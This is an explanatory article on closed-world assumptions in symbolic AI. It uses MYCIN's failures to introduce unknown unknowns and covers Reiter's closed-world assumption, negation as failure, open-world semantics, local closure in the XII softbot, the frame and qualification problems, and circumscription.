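# Closed-World Assumptions in Symbolic AI and the Problem of Unknown Unknowns

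## What is an unknown unknown, and how does a program come to have one?

A program that reasons about the world works from a description that people write or train in advance, and that description is always incomplete. Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit sentences and rules, commonly handles the gaps with a closed-world assumption, under which a program treats any basic fact it cannot derive from its information as false. This works well for a list of scheduled flights but badly when the description omits something that matters. It works worst when the omission is an unknown unknown, something the program has no way of representing. Image classifiers have the same difficulty with kinds of objects absent from their training data, as do robots and software agents in circumstances their designers never considered.

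MYCIN is an early and well-documented case. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It was an expert system, a program that stands in for a specialist in a narrow field. Within its intended use, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a critic of MYCIN, reported this comparison in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), which also describes two ways in which the program failed.

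When a user entered the name of a bacterium that was new to medicine, MYCIN answered "unrecognized response". *Legionella* was new in this sense, because physicians came to understand it and the Legionnaires' disease it causes only after MYCIN was finished. MYCIN did recognize *Vibrio cholerae*, but if a user entered that the patient had it in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead long before then. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this loss is likely to kill the patient.

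### Why only one of the failures is visible

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the check that produces the error message. In 1975 MYCIN had 200 rules and 65 "clinical parameters", which are attributes such as the site of a culture or the identity of an organism. Each parameter had a specification of acceptable answers. For the identity of an organism, the specification pointed to a list of every bacterium in the program. MYCIN compared the physician's answer with the list. If it found no match, it looked for a synonym in its dictionary, then tried to correct the spelling. If both failed, it reported the problem, displayed some sample answers and repeated the question.

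*Legionella* was a novel category for MYCIN, meaning a new kind of thing that belongs in a slot the system already has. MYCIN had a slot for the organism's identity and a list of possible entries, so it had something to compare the new name with.

Even so, the check helped only when someone typed in a name. If the laboratory could describe the organism but not identify it, MYCIN would try to infer the identity from other observations. One of the rules Shortliffe printed concludes, with "strongly suggestive evidence", that an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae. *Legionella* is a gram-negative aerobic rod, though it takes the stain poorly, and it belongs to a different family. A physician who entered those three features would have received a wrong classification with a high score and no error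 message. So whether a program notices a novel category can depend on whether the user enters its name or only its features.

No check of this sort could have caught the cholera failure. *Vibrio cholerae* was a bacterium MYCIN accepted, and tetracycline was a reasonable drug against it. Under the rule that governed a whole consultation, the program had to establish whether some organism required therapy, compile the drugs that might be effective against it, and choose the best of them. Every step succeeded, but the program had no parameter for whether the patient would survive the treatment. This is a missing variable, an aspect of the world that the system has no way to represent. Because the program had nowhere to enter a value for survival, it could not reject an unacceptable one. The cholera patient is also an unmodeled situation, one whose outcome depends on something the model does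 not represent.

The two failures also differ in how hard they are to repair. To add a bacterium, a programmer puts its name on the list, fills in a row in the table of each genus's stain, shape and oxygen needs, and writes some rules about drugs. Adding death would mean rebuilding most of the program, because MYCIN did not represent events that unfold in time. As McCarthy pointed out, it made no prognosis and could not answer a question such as what would happen if the doctor gave this patient penicillin. McCarthy (2006), in *Draft Information in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that nobody could even tell MYCIN that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

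The same omission can be of either kind, depending on the program. If MYCIN had contained a slot called "outcome" that allowed only the values "cured" and "not cured", death would have been a novel category, and a doctor who typed it in would have seen the familiar error message.

### Facts, rules and what a program can talk about

A *fact* is a sentence about particular things, such as "organism 1 is a rod". A *rule* is a general if-then sentence with variables, such as "for any x, if x is a gram-positive coccus that grows in chains, then x is a streptococcus". (MYCIN's version of this rule had a degree of certainty, 0.7, but a strictly logical rule has none.) A *proof* is a finite chain of steps, each applying a rule to known facts or earlier results. The *negation* of a sentence P is its denial, not-P. Given a set of facts and rules, a program may be able to prove P, not-P, or neither.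 The closed-world assumption is a policy for the case where it can prove neither.

Proof in ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. In everyday reasoning, a new fact can force us to withdraw an earlier conclusion, so such reasoning is called *nonmonotonic*. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of the 1984 lecture, gives the example of getting a ride home. You learn that McCarthy has a car and conclude that you might ask him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is at the repair shop, then take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

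McCarthy defines a program's *ontology* as the set of entities its variables range over, which is roughly the set of things it can have information about. People now use the word slightly more broadly, for all the things, properties and categories a program can represent. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN collected answers to many questions about the current patient, but none of its variables ranged over patients, so it could not compare two of them.

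The closed-world assumption therefore did not cause MYCIN's error in the cholera case. The assumption makes a sentence false when the program cannot prove it, so it applies only to sentences the program's language can express. MYCIN's language could not express "The patient will die on the second day", so in MYCIN that sentence was not true, false or undecided. Treating unproved sentences differently would not have changed the recommendation.

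### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in 2002. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gave it a technical sense. A *known unknown* is an uncertain aspect of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly. An *unknown unknown* is an aspect of the world that the system's models do not capture.

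MYCIN handled known unknowns well. A physician could answer any question with UNKNOWN, or attach a number from 1 to 10 to an uncertain answer, and the program converted these numbers into "certainty factors" between −1 and +1. To apply a rule, it multiplied the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the certainty of the rule itself. For example, the rule about gram-negative aerobic rods has a certainty of 0.8. If the stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly sure (0.8) and the oxygen requirement doubtful (0.6), the conclusion has a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

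The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session that used data from a real 34-year-old patient. The smear showed no organisms, and the user left several laboratory values blank. MYCIN still narrowed the cause of the meningitis to four probable bacteria and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, in doses calculated from the patient's weight. It could do this without identifying which of the four was responsible because all four were in its ontology.

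Economists make the same distinction using the terms uncertainty and unawareness. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it occurs. For someone who is unaware of it, the event is not "present to mind", a phrase that *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) takes from earlier work by Modica and Rustichini. More information of the usual kind resolves uncertainty but does little for unawareness. Ten more blood tests would have refined MYCIN's assessment of the bacteria without helping it detect the dehydration.

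Researchers disagree about whether novel categories are unknown unknowns. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts it as a known unknown when a model allows for classes beyond those in its training set. Dietterich treats the new class itself as an unknown unknown, since the model has no representation of it. Both descriptions are fair, because a classifier with a "none of these" output represents the possibility of a new class but nothing about what that class is. Under both usages, a missing variable is an unknown unknown, because the model doesn't represent even the possibility that it exists.

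*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) formalizes this problem by giving the robot a model M = ⟨S, P, A, T⟩. P is a set of predicates (the properties and relations the robot can express), S is the set of states those predicates can describe, A is the set of actions, and T is a function that gives the state resulting from each action in each state. The real environment follows another model, M_gt = ⟨S_gt, P_gt, A, T_gt⟩, which has the same actions but may have additional objects, predicates or effects. The robot's goals are in S_gt, the true set of states, so it may be unable to state them in the terms it starts with. Similarly, MYCIN's users wanted a living patient, but MYCIN had no predicate for "living".

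### Where the omissions lie

Omissions also differ in who could have prevented them. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes four nested sets. The smallest is the task, the range of problems a system must handle to do its job. The second is the modeled universe, everything the system's ontology or features can represent. The third is the known universe, everything the designers know about, and the largest is the possible universe, which is presumably unbounded. In a narrow AI system, the task and the modeled universe coincide because the designers let the program represent only what the task requires.

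While Shortliffe was writing MYCIN, *Legionella* was in the outermost region, possible but unknown to anyone. A few years later it was part of the known universe, but MYCIN's model had not changed. Death from cholera had been in the known universe all along, and the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules certainly knew of it. They considered the effects of treatments when they wrote the rules, but left out death from cholera because it did not seem necessary for choosing an antibiotic.

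Whether the sets nest depends on how the task is defined. If MYCIN's task was to choose an antibiotic, the dying patient falls outside the task, and the sets nest as they should. If the task was to treat the infection, the dying patient falls within the task, which then extends beyond the modeled universe. Designers choose the definition when they write the specification, and a user who understands the task differently gets no warning.

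In 2017 Dietterich gave two reasons why designers cannot simply model everything. First, nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on, or all its consequences. Second, a complete model would be undesirable, because in machine learning the error rate is roughly proportional to the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of every aspect of the world would need an enormous number of examples. The second reason is now somewhat weaker. By 2024 Dietterich judged that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, had made the modeled universe nearly identical to the known universe, but cautioned that what they learn may be unreliable. Writing about cholera often advises giving fluids, so a system trained on it can represent this need, which MYCIN missed. Existing text cannot teach it about a bacterium that nobody has yet described. Even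 when a program can represent a fact, it may not use that fact at the right moment, a difficulty that belongs to what AI researchers and philosophers call the frame problem.

### "Any buildable machines"

McCarthy defines an *informatic situation* as the kinds of information available to a person, animal or program, together with its methods of reasoning. In a *bounded* informatic situation, people decide beforehand which phenomena to take into account. For example, astronomers who calculate an orbit from Newtonian gravity ignore the gas that escapes from a comet and the electromagnetic force of the solar wind. In the "blocks world", a toy domain in early AI, a program can express that one block is on another but not that it is partly on another. This does no harm as long as the robot never leaves a block in an ambiguous position. If people leave out a phenomenon that matters, somebody redesigns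 the system from outside.

In the *common-sense* informatic situation, nobody has fixed in advance which facts may be relevant. In McCarthy's example, a shopper at the butcher's counter remembers that her son likes steak and is arriving by plane that afternoon, so she decides to check whether the flight is on time. An airline information line is now relevant to her shopping, though no sensible theory of shopping for dinner would include one.

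McCarthy (1999), in *A Lot of Concepts*, argued that we can only partly observe the objects around us and only partly know their inner structure, and that these limitations also apply to "any buildable machines". The 2006 draft adds that even beings with much sharper senses than ours could not foresee all the consequences of their actions, because chaotic processes would make this impossible.

This is a strong argument that every machine will lack some facts. It does not establish that every machine must lack the *concepts* for some facts, let alone that it must fail to notice when it lacks them. McCarthy expected machines to get past their first ontology. The 2006 draft points out that nobody redesigns a human being from outside, so humans have to be able to take new phenomena into account by themselves, and a human-level AI system would need the same ability.

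People who must decide whether to use a system need *assurance*, which is a justified claim, supported by evidence and argument, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some thought it would be, provided there was a way to keep the database current with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others replied that the program was not even close to usable outside experiments, because it did not know its own limitations. Regular updates are a reasonable way to handle the novel categories the first group had in mind, but no update schedule answers the second group's objection, which was about cases like cholera. McCarthy's own view was that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense. The safety claim is then about the program and doctor together, and it holds only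 while a doctor reads the recommendation and sees what is missing from it.

Engineers can test a system against every hazard on a list, and they can lengthen the list. Researchers still disagree about whether better ontologies, detectors and procedures will one day let engineers vouch for how a system handles unlisted hazards too, or whether guarantees about any system can only cover what somebody thought to include.

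## When may a program treat whatever it cannot prove as false?

A program that can prove neither a sentence nor its negation still has to return something when a user asks about it. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave the commonest policy its name and its definition. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, put it informally as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". The formal version is narrower than this slogan. Let DB be a database, meaning a set of facts and rules, and let DB ⊬ S mean that no proof of S from DB exists. The closed-world assumption adds the following set of sentences to DB:

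N = {¬P(t) : P is a predicate of DB, t is a list of DB's constants, and DB ⊬ P(t)}

Basic positive facts can be written with the database's own predicates and constants, which are its names for particular things. For every such fact that has no proof, the closed-world assumption adds the negation. The program then answers questions from the database (DB) and these added negations (N) together.

Reiter's small example has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database contains four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. A user asks, "Who does not teach B?" Under the open-world assumption, by which a fact that the program can neither prove nor disprove is unknown, the program returns nobody. It cannot prove that c teaches B or that c doesn't, and the same is true of d. Under the closed-world assumption, it tries to prove that c teaches B,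 fails, and concludes that c does not. It does the same for d. It finds that a and b do teach B, so it answers c and d, as anyone reading the database would.

An open-world program could give the same answer if somebody typed in the negative facts. Four of the twelve possible teacher-student pairs are true, so this would take eight more entries. In a school with 100 teachers and 2,000 students, each taught by ten teachers, it would take 180,000 negative entries beside 20,000 positive ones. Avoiding these entries is Reiter's main reason for the assumption. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), he adds that most of what we know about any world is negative, for example that Air Canada does not fly directly from Vancouver to Moscow, from Toronto to Bombay or from Moscow to Bombay.

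A program that treats whatever it cannot prove as false can answer questions without explicit rules about what is false, but it still needs such rules to check new entries. Suppose a database records that block 2 supports block 3, and someone enters that block 3 supports block 2. To reject the entry, the program needs an explicit rule that two blocks never support each other. The closed-world assumption does not exclude the entry, because the program can prove the second fact once it is in the database.

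### Lists that somebody keeps complete

An airline schedule is the standard case where closure is justified. If the schedule has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a traveler can conclude that the flight does not connect them, because the airline enters all its flights. But if the person compiling the schedule left out an entry because they didn't know whether Air Canada flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the program would report that it did not, since closure treats every missing entry as false.

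*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives other suitable cases, including a company's records of its employees and orders, and university enrollment, which requires a formal sign-up. Enrollment is especially easy because the record partly creates the fact, so someone who never signed up is not a student. A bacterial infection, by contrast, can exist without any record of it.

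Closure can also be hard to spot in a program. Reiter's example is a tree of categories in which dogs are mammals and mammals are animate things. To decide whether the dog Fido is a reptile, a typical 1970s program looked for a path up the tree from "dog" to "reptile", found none, and answered no. But the tree doesn't include the fact that no mammal is a reptile. The assumption that a missing path means "no" was in the search code, so an expert who checked every stated fact would not have found it.

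The choice of predicate also affects what a program concludes from a missing entry. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) describes a company that tracks five orders. An order without an entry counts as on time if the database has a predicate DELAY, but as late if it has ON-TIME instead. The two predicates carry the same information when the records are complete, and Suchenek and Sunderraman recommend recording whichever condition is rarer, to save space. When records may be incomplete, the choice also determines which kind of error the program makes. If a hospital lists only faulty ventilators, the program will treat an uninspected one as working. Listing only ventilators that passed inspection is much safer because the program will then treat an uninspected one as faulty, though this leads to some needless checks.

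### When closure contradicts the database

Closure can make a consistent database inconsistent, which is worse than giving a wrong answer. Suppose a database contains just one sentence, "P(a) or P(b)". It might mean that one of two suppliers, a or b, provides a certain part, though the buyer has forgotten which. Neither P(a) nor P(b) can be proved, so closure adds both ¬P(a) and ¬P(b), which together contradict the original sentence.

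Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of *Horn clauses*. A Horn clause is either a rule whose conclusion is a single basic fact or a prohibition such as "nothing is both a dog and a cat". Plain facts count as rules without conditions. "If x is a component of y, x is a part of y" is a Horn clause, but "If x is a parent of y, x is the father or the mother of y" is not, because its conclusion contains an "or".

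Horn clauses are safe because a program can count every basic fact with a proof as true, and every other basic fact as false, without breaking any clause in a consistent database. If all of a rule's conditions have proofs, joining those proofs and applying the rule proves its conclusion, so the conclusion also counts as true. A prohibition could be broken only if all the things it forbids together had proofs, and then the database would already have been inconsistent. The argument fails for "father or mother" because a program can prove the disjunction without proving either half.

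This safety depends on excluding "either/or" knowledge, which people often have. In another of Reiter's examples, everyone is in city B or city V, and the database records where only two of the four people are. An open-world program can report that each of the others is in B or V, but a closed-world program would contradict itself, because it would also conclude that they are in neither city.

Jack Minker's *generalized closed-world assumption* of 1982 repairs this by being more selective about what it denies. It uses *minimal models*. A model is a complete description of a possible world in which every sentence of the database is true, and it is minimal if no one can remove a positive fact from it without making some sentence false. Minker's rule denies a basic fact only if the fact is false in every minimal model. (McCarthy's *circumscription*, which the next section explains, also works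 by minimizing.)

Suchenek and Sunderraman give the example of a database that records that every individual is male or female, that Marek is male, that Michele is female, and that Fay is a cat. Reiter's rule would make Fay neither male nor female, which contradicts the first record. Under Minker's rule there are two minimal models, one with Fay male and one with Fay female, so the program treats neither possibility as false. It still concludes that Marek is not female and that Michele is not a cat, because both conclusions hold in both models.

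The repair is incomplete because Minker's rule adds only negations of single facts. In both minimal models Fay has only one sex, but the program cannot prove from these negations that Fay is not both. Suchenek and Sunderraman also warn that there can be too many minimal models to check in practice. Even so, when closure fails, a contradiction is easier to manage than an omission, such as a flight missing from the schedule, because a logician can detect the contradiction by looking at the database alone.

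### No other things, no second names, no other facts

Reiter's 1977 report already took for granted that a, b, c and d were all the teachers there were. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated this from two other assumptions that ordinary databases make:

- *Domain closure*: the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. For the teachers, every teacher x satisfies x = a or x = b or x = c or x = d.
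- *Unique names*: different names refer to different individuals, so a ≠ b, a ≠ c, and so on.
- *The closed-world assumption* proper: if a positive fact does not follow from the database, its negation holds.

Each of the three assumptions can fail while the others hold. If the school hires a fifth teacher and nobody updates the program, domain closure is false, and "c and d" is no longer a full list of those who do not teach B. If c is b under her maiden name, unique names is false, and the program's conclusion that c does not teach B is wrong. If d gave B a lesson that nobody recorded, the third assumption is false.

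A novel category violates domain closure, as *Legionella* did when it was missing from MYCIN's list of organisms. If a program represents categories as predicates instead of named things, the false assumption is that the listed predicates cover all the cases. An image classifier makes the same assumption when its probabilities must add up to one over its known classes. Domain closure is at least a definite claim, which an outsider can disprove by producing an individual missing from the list.

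The closed-world assumption proper does not cover a missing variable, such as survival in MYCIN. N contains only negations of facts written with the database's own predicates, so "no other facts" means no other facts of the kinds already in the database. All three assumptions could therefore be true of MYCIN's data even if the patient was dying.

### Negation as failure

A program can compute the part of the set N it needs by trying to prove a fact and noting whether the attempt fails, so nobody has to write out the whole set, which could be enormous. Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules, handles "not" this way. Clark (1978) stated the rule in *Negation as Failure*, which is that a program may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails.

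On its face this is a rule about a search, and it isn't obvious why an unsuccessful search should show anything about the world. Keith Clark's answer was that people who write such rules mean more by them than they write. Suppose the rules for a fact *a* are "*a* if *b*₁", "*a* if *b*₂" and so on up to *b*ₙ. Clark's *completion* replaces them with one stronger sentence:

*a* ↔ *b*₁ ∨ *b*₂ ∨ … ∨ *b*ₙ

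*a* is true if and only if at least one of the listed conditions is. A fact with no rules becomes equivalent to "false". Clark showed that any negation a program reaches by failure also follows from the completed database by ordinary logic. The "only if" half of each sentence states the assumption explicitly, so someone can examine it and disagree.

*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, applies this assumption to the wiring of a house. The user enters only which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken. One rule reads "breaker 1 is ok if it is not provable that breaker 1 is broken". If the user enters only that switches 2 and 3 are up, the program concludes that switch 1 is down and both breakers are ok. If the user then adds that breaker 1 is broken, the program withdraws its conclusion about that breaker, so the reasoning is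 nonmonotonic. This method reduces what the user has to enter, and it works as long as the user has checked the breakers.

A program may also search forever for a proof that does not exist. Given only the rule "*p* if *p*", a Prolog program trying to prove *p* must first prove *p*, so it never stops. The program's completion, *p* ↔ *p*, holds whether *p* is true or false, so it does not settle the question either. Under Reiter's definition, *p* is false because it has no proof. The completion of "*p* if not *p*" is a contradiction. Poole and Mackworth avoid both problems by requiring programmers to arrange facts in levels, so that the conditions for a fact always come from lower levels. The completion is then always consistent and determines whether each fact is true or false.

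A larger difficulty is that an ordinary logic program has only one kind of "not", so it cannot distinguish what someone has ruled out from what nobody has mentioned. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second kind, classical negation, which needs its own proof. In an example that goes back to McCarthy, a school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. Negation as failure lets the bus cross whenever the program has no proof of a train, even if its sensor is broken, whereas classical negation requires proof that no train is coming. A programmer can use both kinds in one program, and has to decide for each condition whether a missing fact should count as false.

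### The open-world choice and its price

The designers of OWL, the Web Ontology Language, instead chose an open-world semantics, in which a statement that cannot be proved is unknown rather than false. OWL describes categories and relations so that programs can combine information from different websites. Sengupta, Krisnadhi and Hitzler (2011) call this semantics reasonable for the web in *Local Closed World Semantics*. Nobody keeps the web complete, and one site often states what another leaves out. If a program treated everything missing from the first site as false before it read the second, it would draw many false conclusions and then have to withdraw them.

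Razniewski and colleagues illustrate both sides with a sample entry on Marie Curie. It lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A closed-world program would wrongly deny that she was ever a French citizen. An open-world program would return "unknown", the best answer it can give from that entry. But it would also return "unknown" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen. If asked for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, it would return no results, because the knowledge base might be missing the US citizenship of any winner. An open-world program can never answer "no" if its knowledge base holds only positive statements. OWL allows negative statements, but somebody must write them, which is the labor that Reiter wanted to avoid.

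The losses extend to simple counting. Sengupta and colleagues take a database in which paper 1 has authors 1 and 2, and paper 2 has author 3. In OWL, it does not follow that paper 1 has at most two authors unless someone closes the "has author" relation. Even then, it does not follow that author 3 did not write paper 1, because OWL does not assume unique names, and "author 3" might be another name for author 1. That conclusion follows if we also assume unique names.

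An open-world program has the advantage that it can mark a question as unsettled, making it a known unknown that somebody can investigate.

### Closing only what someone has checked

Most collections of data are complete in some parts and incomplete in others, so researchers looked for ways to apply the closed-world assumption only to the complete parts. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks by issuing Unix commands. The softbot could not assume a closed world, because it started with almost no information about the files on the machine, but it could use commands to find out. For example, `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. If the softbot runs it on /tex and gets back paper.tex and proofs.tex, it learns that those two files are there and that no others are.

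XII stores these two kinds of information in separate databases. The first holds facts, each marked true or false. The second holds statements of *local closed-world information*, written LCW(…), about where the first is complete. LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex)) means that for every file *f* in /tex, the first database contains the fact that *f* is there. To decide whether a file named foo is in /tex, XII first looks for a stored fact. If there is none, it checks whether an LCW statement covers the question. If one does, the answer is "false". Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and the softbot may have to look.

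Closure gained in this way can also be lost. Suppose the softbot has listed the directory /papers along with the length of every file. If it compresses one file, that file's length becomes unknown, so XII can no longer rely on having all the lengths, although its list of names is still complete. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect, but the softbot can restore closure by measuring that file. Moving a file out does not cause any loss of closure.

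Local closure greatly reduced the softbot's work. On 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable, the softbot examined 420 plans and executed 55 steps with local closure. Without it, the softbot examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and ran out of time on eight problems. In one typical search, it needlessly repeated the listing command 16 times. An agent that can't tell whether a file doesn't exist or just hasn't been found has no reason to stop looking, so a purely open-world assumption leads to wasted work as well as unanswered questions.

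Golden and colleagues point out that the softbot is not assuming a closed world here, because it has performed an action that yields the information. That is true, but the softbot believes the listing is complete because a programmer described `ls -a` as a command that reports all files, so the assumption now lies in that description. Without the "-a", the same command skips files whose names begin with a dot. A programmer who overlooked this would have given the softbot a false closure statement for every directory it visited, and it would have treated those hidden files as nonexistent. XII also assumes that nobody else changes the files. The softbot relaxes this assumption by putting expiry times on its beliefs, including its beliefs about completeness, but someone has to guess how long a directory listing stays accurate.

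In shared databases, an institution can take on the programmer's role. Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, let a database's owner declare a "window of expertise", an area in which a table is complete. A computer science department might declare its telephone list complete for its own members but not for outside collaborators. If the list has no number for an outside biologist, the program answers "unknown". In another example, each county keeps a database of resident car owners and passes on the record whenever an owner moves to another county. The Bronx's table is complete for the Bronx because officials follow that procedure. If one of them forgets, the table stops being complete but looks no different.

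An independent count is sometimes a better check. Razniewski and colleagues suggest searching text for totals, such as the 218 people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and comparing them with the number of entries in the knowledge base. If there are 218 entries and all are correct, the list is complete, and a program may safely reject any other candidate until the next prize is awarded. This works because prize committees publish their decisions. There is no such count for the bacteria that can infect people or the obstacles a robot may meet on a road.

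Razniewski and colleagues also define completeness by comparing the actual knowledge base with an imaginary ideal one. They call the fraction of the ideal's statements that the actual one contains its *recall*. The Curie entry has one of her three citizenships, so its recall for citizenship is 1/3. Closure is safe for exactly those questions where recall is 1. But the ideal knowledge base contains only the truths expressible "with a given set of predicates". If the softbot's language had no predicate for backups, it could have perfect recall for the names, lengths and owners of every file in /tex and still delete the only copy of a thesis.

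## How can a planner assume that nothing else changes and nothing else goes wrong?

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting the situations they will lead to. It bases these predictions on the present situation and a description of each action, but no description can mention everything an action leaves unchanged or everything that might stop it from working. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969 when they tried to prove in logic that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation with whoever is at home there. The proof failed until they added an assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book. They called the general difficulty the *frame problem*. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any reasoner can tell what is relevant, but the original problem was a technical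 one about how to write descriptions of actions.

### A painted object that moves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After the action Paint(x, c), object x has color c, written Color(x, c).
- After the action Move(x, p), object x is at position p, written Position(x, p).

Suppose there are two rules, that painting an object gives it a new color and that moving an object gives it a new position. Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that A is now in the garden, but they don't imply that it is still blue, although any reader would conclude that it is. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every world where the premises are true. Both rules are also true in a world where everything that moves turns green, and in that world A ends up green.

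Applying the closed-world assumption directly makes things worse. The planner can't prove "A is blue after the move", so it would count that statement as false. It can't prove that A is red or green after the move either, so it would conclude that A no longer has any color.

The obvious remedy is to write down what each action leaves alone. Sentences that do this are *frame axioms*, and the example needs two of them:

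- If Color(x, c) holds before Move(x, p), it still holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) holds before Paint(x, c), it still holds afterwards.

Frame axioms give the right answer, but they don't scale. With M actions and N properties, there are M × N action-property pairs, and almost all of them need a frame axiom because most actions change very few properties. If a planner has 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes five properties, then 49,500 of the 50,000 pairs need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at about twice M × N, because a yes-or-no property needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Some frame axioms also need conditions. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2003), dropping an object never changes its color, but it leaves the object unbroken only if it is not fragile.

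People assume by default that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia. Nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its color, and a programmer may not think of that until later. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding information never removes a conclusion. Once a program can prove that an object is still blue after a move, information about paint pots can only contradict that conclusion, not remove it.

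### Spoons and oars

Two related problems concern effects and conditions that the description of an action leaves out.

The *ramification problem* is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. If a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon comes out too. It would be impractical to list every object a cup might hold under "take out the cup", but a general rule that things in a container are wherever the container is would cover them all. This rule conflicts with inertia, which would leave the spoon in the cupboard, so the planner also needs a way to decide which takes precedence.

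The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

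A single rule can create both problems. McIlraith (1997) points out in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that constraints on what can be true together imply both indirect effects and extra preconditions. Suppose a shelf has room for only one vase, and a robot tries to put a second vase on it. Either the first vase falls off, which is an indirect effect, or the robot fails to place the second, which is an unmet precondition. The constraint alone does not determine which happens.

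### The solver who proposed a bridge

McCarthy explained the qualification problem with an old puzzle in the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of the 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where there is a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. How can all six get across?

Saul Amarel had represented the puzzle for a computer with three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings and starts 331, 220, 321. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies the step from the English text to these three digits.

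McCarthy imagined giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge. He replies that it doesn't rule one out either, and you have to agree. When you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. You give up and tell him the solution, but he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. You add that the boat is sound and has oars, and he suggests that a sea monster might swallow it.

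McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People solve the puzzle without such a sentence, so he looked for a form of reasoning that would let a program do the same.

### Circumscription step by step

Circumscription is the rule McCarthy proposed. A program that uses it assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. Let A(P) be a sentence containing the predicate P, and let Φ be any candidate description of the things that satisfy P. Circumscribing P in A(P) gives this formula:

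[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If the candidate meets every requirement that A places on P, and everything that fits the candidate has property P, then nothing else has property P.

McCarthy's simplest example has one sentence: A is a block, B is a block and C is a block. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take "x is A, B or C" as the candidate.
2. Check that the candidate meets the requirements. The sentence requires A, B and C to be included, and they are.
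3. Check that everything fitting the candidate is a block. The original sentence guarantees this.
4. Conclude that A, B and C are the only blocks.

If someone adds that D is a block, the candidate fails at step 2 and the conclusion no longer follows. The reasoning is therefore nonmonotonic.

Circumscription also handles "either/or" sentences, for which Reiter's closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction. From "A is a block or B is a block", circumscription lets us conclude that either A or B is the only block. So if A and B are different things, they cannot both be blocks. Minker's rule does not allow this kind of conclusion.

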